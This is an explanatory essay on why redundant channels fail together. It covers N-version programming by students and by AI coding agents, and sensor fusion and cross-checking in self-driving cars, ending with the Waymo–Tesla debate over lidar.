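Positive correlation between failures hurts a redundant pair but helps a chain in which every step must succeed. Li studied a pipeline in which a language model first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack, so a mistake at either step spoils the result. If the two steps fail with probabilities p_A and p_B, the chance of at least one mistake is p_A + p_B − P(both fail), which falls as the mistakes coincide more often, provided p_A and p_B stay the same.

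In Li's worked example, two steps each fail 5 percent of the time, and their failures have a correlation of about 0.3, the average in the experiments. At least one step then fails 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 9.75 percent if the failures were independent. If the same two components were redundant channels, both would fail 1.67 percent of the time instead of 0.25 percent, or 6.7 times as often. A self-driving car can have both arrangements, because its planner depends on its object detector and each may have a backup. Engineers should want a detector and its backup to fail on different inputs, but this reasoning doesn't apply to the detector and the planner.

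### Twenty-seven programs

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. Chen and Avizienis proposed it in 1978. Its advocates expected joint failures to be so rare that each version would need less testing, and someone suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write Pascal programs for a simple anti-missile system, and told them not to discuss the work. Given up to 100 simulated radar echoes, each program checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle, and decides whether to launch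 an interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from every program.

The researchers then ran every program on the same million random inputs. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, and the average was about 700.

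Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on software engineering, calculates that independence would predict 127 such inputs, which makes the coincident-failure ratio about 10. Knight and Leveson tested whether chance could explain the excess by dividing it by the standard deviation expected under independence. The result was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99 percent confidence.

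Programs written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on 936, including all 323 that the Virginia program failed on. If their failures were independent, the expected overlap would be 0.3 inputs. The actual overlap is over 1,000 times that, although the correlation between their failures (phi) is only about 0.59.

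The researchers found 45 faults, and about half appeared in two or more programs. Some of the unshared faults were slips, such as typing the wrong index in a list of coordinates. The shared ones were subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but near zero degrees the cosine barely changes, so rounding can make two different angles look equal. Three points lie on a line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and other programmers forgot to check for one of these two possibilities.

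Similar faults didn't always cause failures on the same inputs. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but those failures coincided on only eight inputs. The forgotten angle caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 were on inputs where the first program also failed.

### The critics

Avizienis and three of his former students, Kelly, Lyu and Joseph, criticized the experiment for years. They argued that the students in it had followed no strict development process, that 200 tests were far too few, and that their own experiments at UCLA had found hardly any identical faults. In one UCLA experiment, six programs contained 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

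In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that it was wrong to count identical faults. A vote fails when programs fail on the same input, which unrelated faults in different parts of two programs can cause. None of the UCLA experiments had tested for independence. Knight and Leveson's programs also failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that reported failure rates. In a study by Kelly, the average failure rate was 27 percent, although those test cases may have been deliberately difficult. A NASA project whose team included Kelly developed 20 programs at four universities, much as the critics recommended. It also found that failures were not independent.

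Joseph also objected that a vote gives a wrong answer only if the wrong programs agree with each other. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it gives no answer when one is needed. That is true of an interceptor, but less true of a machine that can stop safely when its channels disagree. Since an error in any of 241 outputs could count as a failure, the programs may have made different errors in some of the 1,255 coincident failures.

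Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument about independence, but their critics may have been right that a better process reduces the overlap in failures. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, cite a later experiment in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner procedure greatly reduced the number of coincident failures. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that independence did not hold for their problem, and that designers of life-critical systems should wait for more evidence before relying on N-version programming.

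### The value of a vote

Voting can help even if failures are correlated. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, re-examined the Virginia and Irvine programs. The average single program failed on 698 inputs in a million. The average trio, with a two-out-of-three vote, failed on 37, a 19-fold improvement. Given the individual failure rates, the average trio would have failed on about one input in a million if failures had been independent.

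Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three ordinary versions would be more reliable than one version built with three times the effort. He assumed that the gain from voting grows as the versions improve. In response, Littlewood and colleagues imitated a better development process by removing the worst programs one at a time. Voting reduced failures by a factor of 11 without the worst program, 7 without the worst four, and 92 without the worst 15, though very few joint failures were left to count by then.

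The NASA data tended to show the opposite trend, with voting helping less when single programs were more reliable. Voting reduced failures 64-fold in a condition where single programs failed about 6 times in 1,000, but only twofold where they failed about 4 times in 100,000. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that it is very difficult to predict which trend a new project will follow. This is also why a beta factor from one software project is a poor guide to the next.

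### Coding agents

Three versions of a program used to cost roughly three times as much as one. AI coding agents have made extra versions cheap, so researchers have returned to the old experiments. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to agents from five systems, running 23 models. Each model attempted the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 passed the 200 tests, and the researchers then ran them on a million random inputs.

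Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The excess was 29 standard deviations.

Most of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the only circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they don't.

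This mistake appeared in programs in all three languages and from every agent system except OpenAI's Codex, whose 11 programs never failed. Among pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 out of 146 had a phi of exactly 1, meaning that both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues then took a majority vote within every possible trio of programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

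The average of 387 is misleading because one program accounts for more than half of all the failures. It failed on 10,469 inputs, more than 10,000 of which no other program got wrong. Voting with two better programs removes those failures, which explains about four-fifths of the improvement, but discarding the program would remove them too. It failed about once in every 96 inputs and passed the 200 tests by luck; a thousand tests would almost certainly have caught it. Without it, the published figures imply that voting lowers the average only from 173 to 123.

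One shared fault causes almost all the failures that remain after voting. The same figures imply that 18 of the 48 programs, including the worst one, failed on the same 419 inputs. A trio fails on those inputs if it contains at least two of the 18, as 31 percent of trios do. By comparison, 37.5 percent of single programs have the fault.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
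| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Prediction under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Coincident-failure ratio | about 10 | 3.7 |
| Average failures, one program → trio | 698 → 37 | 387 → 131 |
| The same without the worst program | 354 → 32 | 173 → 123 |

Voting helped the agents much less, even though their lower ratio suggests more independence. An input counts only once in the ratio for a whole group, whether two programs fail on it or eighteen. The worst program also raises the number predicted under independence. Without that program, the prediction falls to about 31 while the observed number stays at 429, so the ratio rises to about 14.

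The experiment covers one problem, with only one attempt for each combination of agent, model and language. *Galápagos* (2024) describes an earlier tool with a narrower aim, from some of the same researchers. It shows how a language model can rewrite an existing program in different ways, with a mathematical proof that each variant does the same thing. The variants can protect against a faulty compiler, but they necessarily share every mistake in the original.

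### A wider range of problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems instead of one. Twelve language models wrote solutions in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers left out problems that were too easy or too hard to reveal differences, and discarded solutions that failed three basic tests.

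They compared the improvement in reliability that voting achieved over a single program with the improvement they calculated for programs that fail independently. Groups of three achieved 0.43 of that possible gain, and groups of five achieved 0.44. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five.

Mixing models helped most. Trios from a single model achieved 0.27 of the possible gain, compared with 0.44 for trios from at least two models. Mixing languages helped less, and varying the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary inputs. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory, in which joint failures concentrate on hard inputs.

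No combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone reached a reliability of 0.98, and the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. The twelve models didn't include the strongest ones available, so reliability would probably be higher today. A developer would still need to compare any vote with the best single program, since a vote that beats only the average may waste computing time.

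Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw of using totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged on it. Different patterns of failure still help a voter, which only has to produce the right output for one input at a time. But they can falsely suggest that the programs use different logic, and a new kind of input might make all of them fail.

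### Human and machine programs

Almeida and colleagues tested pairs instead of trios, and counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed. They used three old contest problems for which thousands of people had submitted solutions before language models existed, and had 14 models write new ones. They then compared groups of programs with the same average failure rate. The table gives the factor by which a second program reduced failures on two of the problems:

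| Pair | 3n+1, each program failing 1 in 10,000 | Factovisors, each program failing 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| If failures were independent | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Two human programs | 168 | 212 |
| Two machine programs | 3,344 | 119 |
| One of each | 6,342 | 407 |

The mixed pair did best on both problems. Its coincident-failure ratio was about 1.6 on 3n+1, close to independence, but still almost 250 on Factovisors, which asks whether one number divides the factorial of another.

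The test inputs may explain why people and machines differed so much on 3n+1. The task is to find which whole number between i and j takes the most steps to reach 1 when a simple rule is applied repeatedly. The researchers tested every i from 1 to 100 with every j from 1 to 50. On 3,725 of these 5,000 inputs, human programs failed about 43 percent of the time and programs from commercial models only about 2.5 percent. That is exactly the number of inputs in which i is larger than j. Many people had probably written a loop that counts up from i to j, which does nothing if i is larger. The models may have avoided this mistake because discussions of the problem have been online for years, so the result may not carry over to a new problem.

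On the third problem, which asks for the prime factors of a factorial, model-written programs did badly on nearly every test. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models misread requirements such as the exact output format. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, made the programs fail together less often on the other two problems but made little difference on this one.

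Some groups failed together less often than independence would predict, as Littlewood and Miller had said was possible. One set of pairs on the 3n+1 problem combined a human-written program with one written by a smaller, openly available model. Its improvement factor was over 2.9 million, compared with the 100,000 expected under independence. The researchers warn against taking this figure at face value, because the machine-written programs were often unreliable and most of the pairs' reliability came from the human-written program. At such low failure rates, the result can also depend on whether a single kind of fault happens to remain in the group.

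All of these factors are based on the assumption that a pair succeeds whenever either program is right. That assumption suits an emergency shutdown that either channel can trigger, but not a calculation such as 3n+1, where two different answers don't show which one is correct.

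## How do several sensors check one another?

Two programs written from one specification tend to fail on the same hard inputs. Sensors that work on different physical principles are more likely to fail on different inputs, since darkness can blind a camera but does not affect radar. Engineers call each physical kind of sensing a modality, and self-driving cars rely mainly on three.

A camera records brightness and colour in fine detail, such as the text on a sign, but software has to work out distances from the geometry of the images. A lidar sends out laser light, usually in pulses, and times the reflections, which gives accurate distances to many points. A radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding, but its picture is much coarser.

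*Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of vehicle sensors, rates how three types of sensor perform in rain and fog. *3D Human Pose and Shape Estimation from LiDAR Point Clouds* (2025) adds that lidar has trouble with glass, and that wood and glass can be nearly invisible to radar.

| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | brightness and colour | distance to many points | distance, direction and speed |
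| In the dark | poor | good | good |
| In rain | poor | medium | good |
| In fog | poor | poor | good |
| Other problems | glare, drops on the lens | glass, dark surfaces, other lidars | wood, glass, echoes that create "ghost" objects |

Sensors also break, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the ways. Camera pixels die, lasers lose power and radar amplifiers weaken. A knock or a change in temperature can shift a sensor's alignment, and its built-in software can fail before the data reaches any neural network. The researchers also released 94 routines that add such faults to recorded data, so developers can test their systems without damaging real sensors.

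Cameras, lidar and radar still share some weaknesses. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, and dirt or ice can cover any of the three. The K-Radar dataset, recorded partly in bad weather, has 58 driving sequences, which *RAF* (2026) sorts by the state of the camera image. In 9 of them, snow, rain or fog hid every object from the camera, and the same weather may have degraded the lidar and radar too.

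### Combining two readings

Suppose a radar puts the car ahead at 50 m with a standard error of 0.5 m, and a camera puts it at 54 m with a standard error of 2 m. The standard error is the typical size of a sensor's random error, and its square is the variance. The usual way to combine the readings is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. The radar's weight is 1/0.5² = 4, and the camera's is 1/2² = 0.25:

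distance = (4 × 50 + 0.25 × 54) / (4 + 0.25) ≈ 50.2 m

standard error = √(1 / (4 + 0.25)) ≈ 0.49 m

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), shows that this is the most likely distance if the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The combined error is then always smaller than either sensor's own. Here it only falls from 0.5 m to 0.49 m, because the radar has 94 percent of the weight.

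The camera is more useful as a check on the radar. If both sensors are working, the variance of the difference between their readings is the sum of their variances, 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, so its standard error is about 2.06 m. The observed difference of 4 m is 1.94 standard errors. Working sensors differ by less than 1.96 standard errors 95 percent of the time, so this pair narrowly passes a 95 percent test. The pair would have failed if the camera had read 54.1 m.

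Passing the test is only weak evidence that the radar is accurate. If a fault adds 4 m to every radar reading, eight times the radar's normal error, the test catches it only about half the time. The fault has to add about 7.4 m before the test catches it 95 percent of the time. Adding a rough sensor to a precise one can improve accuracy slightly, but the rough sensor can catch only the precise one's large errors.

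It's important to run the test before combining the readings, because one wrong reading always shifts a weighted average. If the radar read 500 m, for example, the average would be about 474 m. An airliner instead uses the middle of three values, which one wrong reading doesn't always shift.

### Errors that two sensors share

Comparing two sensors can't reveal an error that affects both equally. Suppose a car is approaching at 20 m/s, and a fault in the shared clock makes the computer treat readings that are a tenth of a second old as current. Both sensors then put the car 2 m too far away. The difference between their readings doesn't change, so the test gives the same result. The combined distance is also 2 m too long, about four times its stated standard error.

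Two sensors can also share random errors, for example if vibration shakes both. With the weights above, the combined reading is less accurate than the radar alone once the correlation between the two errors exceeds about 0.13. The formula would still give a standard error of 0.49 m.

Software can also create correlation by counting the same evidence twice. This happens when a camera's tracking software uses a radar reading to estimate distance, and another program then combines that estimate with the same reading. Treating one radar reading as two independent readings lowers the stated error from 0.5 m to 0.35 m without adding any information. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, warns that independence routinely fails when several machines pool their estimates.

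If engineers know the correlation, they can include it in the calculation. Often they don't, and a method called covariance intersection is designed for this case. For a single quantity, it takes a weighted average of the two inverse variances:

1/σ² = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard errors, σ is the combined one, and ω is a number from 0 to 1 that the engineer or the software chooses, usually to minimize σ. Covariance intersection can't count the same evidence twice, because it adds only a share of each inverse variance instead of adding both in full, as the ordinary method does.

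For the radar and the camera, the best choice is ω = 1, which ignores the camera and gives 50 m with a standard error of 0.5 m. For a single quantity, the method always uses only the more precise reading, and combining two equally precise readings is no better than using one.

The method is more useful when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose the radar's standard error is 0.5 m in distance and 2 m sideways, and the camera's is 2 m in distance and 0.5 m sideways. Setting ω to ½ gives a standard error of about 0.69 m in both directions. If the errors were independent, the ordinary method would give 0.49 m.

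*Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains geometrically why covariance intersection is safe. The uncertainty about a position on the ground can be drawn as an ellipse. Whatever the correlation between two estimates, the best possible combination of them has an ellipse that fits inside the overlap of the original two. Covariance intersection produces an ellipse that contains the whole overlap, so it never overstates the precision. However, the result is pessimistic because the method cannot use whatever independent information the two estimates contain (*State Estimation*, 2026).

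The guarantee also requires each sensor's stated error to be large enough. Covariance intersection would not have helped with the faulty clock, since neither sensor's standard error allowed for that fault.

### Predict, compare, update

A car's sensors take many readings a second, and earlier readings can help check new ones. The Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for combining measurements over time, does this in three steps.

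The filter first predicts the distance to the car ahead. Suppose its last estimate was 51 m, with a standard error of 0.5 m, and the gap is closing at 10 m/s. A tenth of a second later, the car should be 50 m away. The other driver may have braked or accelerated, so the filter adds some variance, say 0.11, to the existing 0.25. The prediction then has a variance of 0.36 and a standard error of 0.6 m.

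Next, it compares the prediction with a new reading. If the radar reads 50.8 m, the difference is 0.8 m. The variance of that difference is 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, so its standard error is 0.78 m. The reading fits the prediction because the difference is only about one standard error.

Finally, it moves the prediction 0.36/0.61, or 59 percent, of the way towards the reading, which gives an updated estimate of 50.5 m with a standard error of 0.38 m. This is the same inverse-variance weighting as before, with the prediction in place of a second sensor.

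A reading of 57 m would be nine standard errors from the prediction, so the filter would reject it. This kind of test is called a gate. The prediction can also serve as a third estimate when two sensors disagree, but it isn't independent of them because it comes from their earlier readings.

A gate, which rejects readings too far from the predicted value, can reject correct ones. With a 95 percent threshold, it rejects one good reading in 20, or one every two seconds for a sensor that takes ten a second. More seriously, the prediction may be wrong. If another car cuts in 30 m ahead, the radar's correct reading is about 26 standard errors from the prediction. Software that discarded this reading would miss the nearest car, so tracking software normally lets a rejected reading start a track for a new object.

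A gate also tends to miss slow changes. If a radar's error grows by a centimetre per reading, each new reading is close to the prediction, and the estimate drifts along with the sensor. Gammelli and colleagues recommend keeping a running average for each sensor of the squared difference between reading and prediction, divided by the expected variance of that difference. For a single quantity, this average should be about 1. If it stays well above 1, the software can give that sensor less weight or estimate the sensor's bias along with the distance.

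A robot's camera can slowly shift relative to its lidar as temperatures change. A filter can work out the shift by matching points that both sensors detect. This works only if the lidar stays accurate.

### Overlapping intervals

The methods so far assume that engineers know how large a sensor's errors typically are, but a broken sensor can produce any reading. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) proposed a method that requires engineers to know only how many sensors may fail at once, not how they fail.

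Each sensor gives an interval instead of a single number, and a working sensor's interval always contains the true value. If at most f of n sensors are faulty, at least n − f intervals contain the true value. The algorithm finds the smallest and largest values that lie in at least n − f intervals, and outputs the range between them.

For example, four sensors measure the distance to an obstacle, and at most one is faulty:

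| Sensor | Interval |
|---|---|
| A | 46 to 50 m |
| B | 48 to 58 m |
| C | 47 to 54 m |
| D | 54.1 to 58.1 m |

The true distance must lie in at least three intervals. Only distances from 48 to 50 m do, so the system outputs that range. Sensor D's interval lies entirely outside it, so D must be faulty and the system can stop using it.

If D's interval moves 10 cm closer, it touches C's at 54 m, so that distance now also lies in three intervals (B, C and D). Either A or D must be faulty, since their intervals don't overlap, but nothing shows which. The output therefore has to cover both possibilities and jumps to 48–54 m.

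Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used proof-checking software to verify that the output always contains the true value if no more than f sensors are faulty. Rushby also warns that a sudden jump in the output could jolt the machine that relies on it. A variant by Schmid and Schossmaier avoids the jump. For one faulty sensor, its output runs from the second-highest lower limit to the second-lowest upper limit. In the example, this gives 48 to 54 m both before and after D moves, which is steadier but somewhat less precise before the move.

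The number of sensors limits how precise the output can be. If one of three sensors is faulty and gives a very wide interval, the output can be wider than the interval from either working sensor. When fewer than a third of the sensors are faulty, the output is no wider than the interval from at least one working sensor. Guaranteeing this with one faulty sensor therefore takes at least four sensors.

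The sensors don't have to be the same kind. Marzullo points out that a pressure gauge can serve as a thermometer, because the pressure of a gas in a sealed container depends on its temperature. This is a good way to add diversity, although both sensors then depend on the container not leaking.

With an interval, engineers must also decide how the machine should act when the true value is uncertain. In one of Marzullo's examples, a relief valve must open when the pressure in a tank exceeds a limit. To prevent an explosion, the valve should open if any value in the interval is above the limit, even though it will sometimes open unnecessarily. But a chemical that is dangerous to add at low pressure should be added only if every value in the interval is above the minimum. Similarly, a car should brake as if the obstacle were at the nearest distance in the interval, and overtake only if even the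 shortest gap in the interval is long enough.

The weak point is the assumption about f, the maximum number of faulty sensors. On the A320 near Perpignan, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors were wrong. Suppose they both gave 3 to 5 degrees, and the working one gave 14 to 16. If f is 1, the output is 3 to 5 degrees, which is wrong. If f is 2, the output is 3 to 16 degrees, which includes the true angle but is too wide to control the aircraft with. It would still have shown that the sensors couldn't be relied on.

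### Raw data, features or finished detections

The methods above combine numbers, such as distances. A neural network that detects objects takes images and lidar points as input, and engineers can combine the two at three stages.

- **Early fusion** combines the raw data, for example by giving each lidar point the colour of the matching pixel, before a network looks for objects.
- **Middle fusion** combines features, the numbers that a network's inner layers calculate from each sensor's data. Many designs place the features from both sensors on a shared map of the ground seen from above, known as a bird's-eye view.
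- **Late fusion** gives each sensor its own detector, and a further step combines the finished detections.

With late fusion, each sensor and its detector form a separate channel, so the system can compare the channels' outputs. How much this helps depends on how often the detectors miss the same objects. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, and checked which of the 187,544 labelled objects each detector found. The last column shows how often both detectors would have missed an object if their misses were independent.

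| Distance | Both found it | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither | Neither, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

The coincident-failure ratio for all objects is about 1.5, and phi is about 0.4. Misses are so common here that the ratio couldn't have been higher than about 1.9. So even two different modalities tend to miss the same objects. Distance is one reason, since a faraway pedestrian covers few pixels and reflects few laser pulses. But misses overlap within each distance band too, so distance can't be the only reason.

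These figures understate how well the detectors would work on the road. An object counted as found only if the detector's box overlapped the true one by more than 30 percent, measured from above. A detector that placed a 40 cm traffic cone about 25 cm to one side would therefore have been scored as missing it, even though the warning would still be useful to a driver.

The sensors compensated for each other in some cases. About 16.8 percent of traffic cones were detected only by the camera, compared with 2.9 percent of trucks. Lidar can detect a truck's large surface from far away, but small objects reflect few of its laser pulses.

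Disagreement was also too common to treat as a sign of a fault. Of all the objects, 31 percent were found by only one of the two detectors, as were 24 percent of those within 10 m. A car that stopped whenever its detectors disagreed would hardly move. A change in the pattern would be a more useful sign, such as a sudden rise in the number of nearby objects that only the lidar finds, which might mean that the camera is dirty.

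### Accuracy and the cross-check

Late fusion combines the detections from each sensor, so it discards evidence too weak to produce a detection. Suppose a camera shows a faint shape that might be a pedestrian, and a lidar gets five reflections from the same place. If neither is strong enough for a detection on its own, late fusion has nothing to combine. A network that receives the features from both sensors can combine the weak evidence and detect the pedestrian.

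Cao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They scored detectors by mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100. The camera-only detector scored 55.0 and the lidar-only detector 65.5. Late fusion scored 66.7, and four detectors that combine features scored between 67.3 and 72.1. These detectors also differ in other ways, so the stage of fusion may not explain the whole gap. The lidar-only detector is a version of one of the four, TransFusion. Adding the camera to it raised the score by 2.0 points, compared with 1.2 for late fusion.

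Combining data even earlier doesn't always help much. *LiteFusion* (2025) reports that feeding raw lidar points into a camera-based detector raised its score on nuScenes by only 0.9 points, because the two kinds of data are so different.

Combining features has a safety drawback. Training adjusts a network to make as few errors as possible on its training data. If the lidar works in nearly all of that data and usually gives the better information, the network comes to depend on it, and training rarely penalises the network for being useless without lidar.

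Suppose training has fixed the weights of the radar and camera from earlier at 94 and 6 percent. If the radar fails and its input becomes zero, the weighted sum is about 0.06 × 54, which puts the car ahead at roughly 3 m. The camera is still working and would have given 54 m on its own. Real networks are more complicated, but something similar can happen to them. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) warns that corrupting one sensor's data can severely reduce what a detector gets from the other.

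A network that combines sensor features also loses the cross-check, because it produces one set of detections and leaves no separate answers to compare. Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion can hide the effects of a degraded sensor without identifying which sensor is at fault. A car might drive for weeks with a failing camera, and nobody would know until the lidar could no longer compensate.

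### Removing or corrupting a sensor

The simplest way to find out how much a detector depends on a sensor is to remove the sensor. Graf notes that this shows that accuracy fell, but not which quantities each sensor was supplying. It's still the most common kind of experiment, and several recent ones used BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and lidar features in a bird's-eye view.

*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) blocked up to 90 percent of the lidar data while keeping the camera images clean, and then did the reverse. BEVFusion performed well with poor images when the lidar data was clean, but its accuracy dropped sharply with no lidar data. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) tested a range of detectors on corrupted nuScenes data, and all of them lost more accuracy when the lidar was corrupted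 than when the camera was. It also tested heavy fog, snow and motion blur on both sensors at once, which left no clean sensor data to fall back on.

Some dependence on lidar is reasonable, since lidar-only detectors tend to be more accurate than camera-only ones. A test of redundancy should compare the combined detector, after it loses its lidar, with an ordinary camera-only detector. If the combined detector does worse, combining the features has removed a backup that the camera alone would have provided. Comparing the combined detector only with its own accuracy when both sensors work doesn't show whether this has happened.

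*MambaFusion* (2026) reports results on nuScenes-C, a version of nuScenes with 20 kinds of corruption, including bad weather, sensor noise and motion blur. The MambaFusion detector averaged 68.5 on the corrupted data, down 8.5 percent from 74.9 on clean data. BEVFusion averaged 61.3 on the corrupted data, and TransFusion 58.8. RoboFusion, another detector designed for robustness, fell 8.6 percent, from 69.9 to 63.9. Corruption reduced MambaFusion's and RoboFusion's scores by almost the same proportion, so MambaFusion's lead over RoboFusion on corrupted data comes from its higher accuracy on clean data.

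Combining sensors helped on average. In the same comparison, a lidar-only detector averaged about 50, and camera-only detectors averaged between 19 and 23. But an average over 20 kinds of corruption can hide one that makes a detector useless, so a safety engineer would also want to see the worst result.

Misalignment can cause problems even when both sensors work perfectly. If a camera is half a degree out of line, an object 50 m away appears about 44 cm to one side, which is enough to match many of a pedestrian's lidar points with background pixels. If the camera image is a tenth of a second older than the lidar data, a car crossing at 15 m/s is 1.5 m out of place. *MambaFusion* (2025), which describes a different detector with the same name, includes a test with unsynchronised camera and lidar data. Its detector did better than the others in that test, possibly because it can match information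 across the whole scene instead of only at the same spot.

Late fusion tolerates small misalignments better because it only has to match whole objects. It still needs a rule for deciding when two detections are the same object, and a large enough misalignment can make it count one pedestrian as two.

### Training for missing sensors

Developers can make a network less dependent on one sensor by removing that sensor's data from some training examples, so that the network has to learn to use the other sensor. *SARFusion* (2026) lists this among several existing remedies but takes a different approach, in which the network chooses a camera branch, a lidar branch or a combined branch for each possible object. A single choice for the whole image would be too crude because, although weather tends to affect a whole scene, distance or an obstruction may affect only one object.

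Other designs account for sensors that fail completely. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) adds a module to BEVFusion to handle missing or corrupted camera or lidar data, and reports substantially better performance than existing bird's-eye-view designs in many such cases. Paek and Kong (2025), in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, criticise designs that assume every sensor is always available. Their detector combines camera, lidar and radar data, and still works when some of those sensors fail.

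These methods make the combined detector a better single channel, but they don't restore the cross-check between sensors. The network decides internally how much weight to give each sensor, and engineers can't easily inspect that decision. To make it more visible, Cao and colleagues used their records of which detector found which objects to map each sensor's reliability around the car by distance, direction and density of lidar points. Engineers can examine the map before the car goes on the road. Adding it to four existing detectors raised their scores by between 0.1 and 1.3 points. However, the map describes how the sensors usually perform, so it wouldn't reveal that a particular camera had just failed.

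A car can have both the accuracy and the cross-check if it runs a separate single-sensor detector alongside the combined one. This takes more computing power, and engineers have to decide what the car should do when the two detectors give different results. The extra detector can be much simpler if it only has to detect large obstacles directly ahead.

Separate detectors check one another less reliably when someone is trying to fool them. Security researchers have shown that a single object can mislead camera and lidar detectors at the same time, because its shape affects both the image and the laser reflections. Mud on a camera lens doesn't tend to cause the same mistake in the lidar, but an attacker can look for an object that misleads both.

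## Do self-driving cars need more than cameras?

Waymo and Tesla both carry passengers in cars without drivers, but they disagree about sensors. Eastland (2026), in *特斯拉被困纯视觉*, counts 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars on Waymo's sixth-generation car. Tesla's Cybercab has eight cameras and no lidar or radar, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. It also has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, has a third design, which uses cameras for one channel and radar and lidar for another.

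### Waymo's case

In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai argues that those miles have settled the debate, and that safe driverless service at scale takes more than cameras. Thirumalai says the sensors back one another up and each has strengths the others lack. Waymo's cars also carry detailed maps, which Thirumalai treats as another input and finds especially helpful in poor visibility.

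Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argued in a talk reported in Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* that for a car that has to be much safer than a person, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". He accepts that people drive with just their eyes, and that cameras are a reasonable choice for matching human drivers or assisting them.

Gains from better software might level off in a car that relies only on cameras. Suppose that, because of darkness or glare, 1 pedestrian in 100,000 leaves no usable trace in the camera images. Better software could cut the car's misses from 1 in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 100,000, but no further. A lidar that detects most of the pedestrians the cameras can't capture would allow the miss rate to keep falling. The case for adding lidar therefore depends on how many hazards cameras can't record, compared with how many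 they record but the software misinterprets.

Waymo has shown examples of hazards that cameras barely record. In one, lidar picked out a pedestrian in a Phoenix dust storm. Electrek (2026) describes others in which people climbed over a concrete barrier onto a road at night and children chased dogs across an unlit street. Fortune (2025) reports an earlier presentation in which lidar was quicker than the cameras to detect people about to step into the road. Waymo chose these clips, so they show that such cases happen but not how often.

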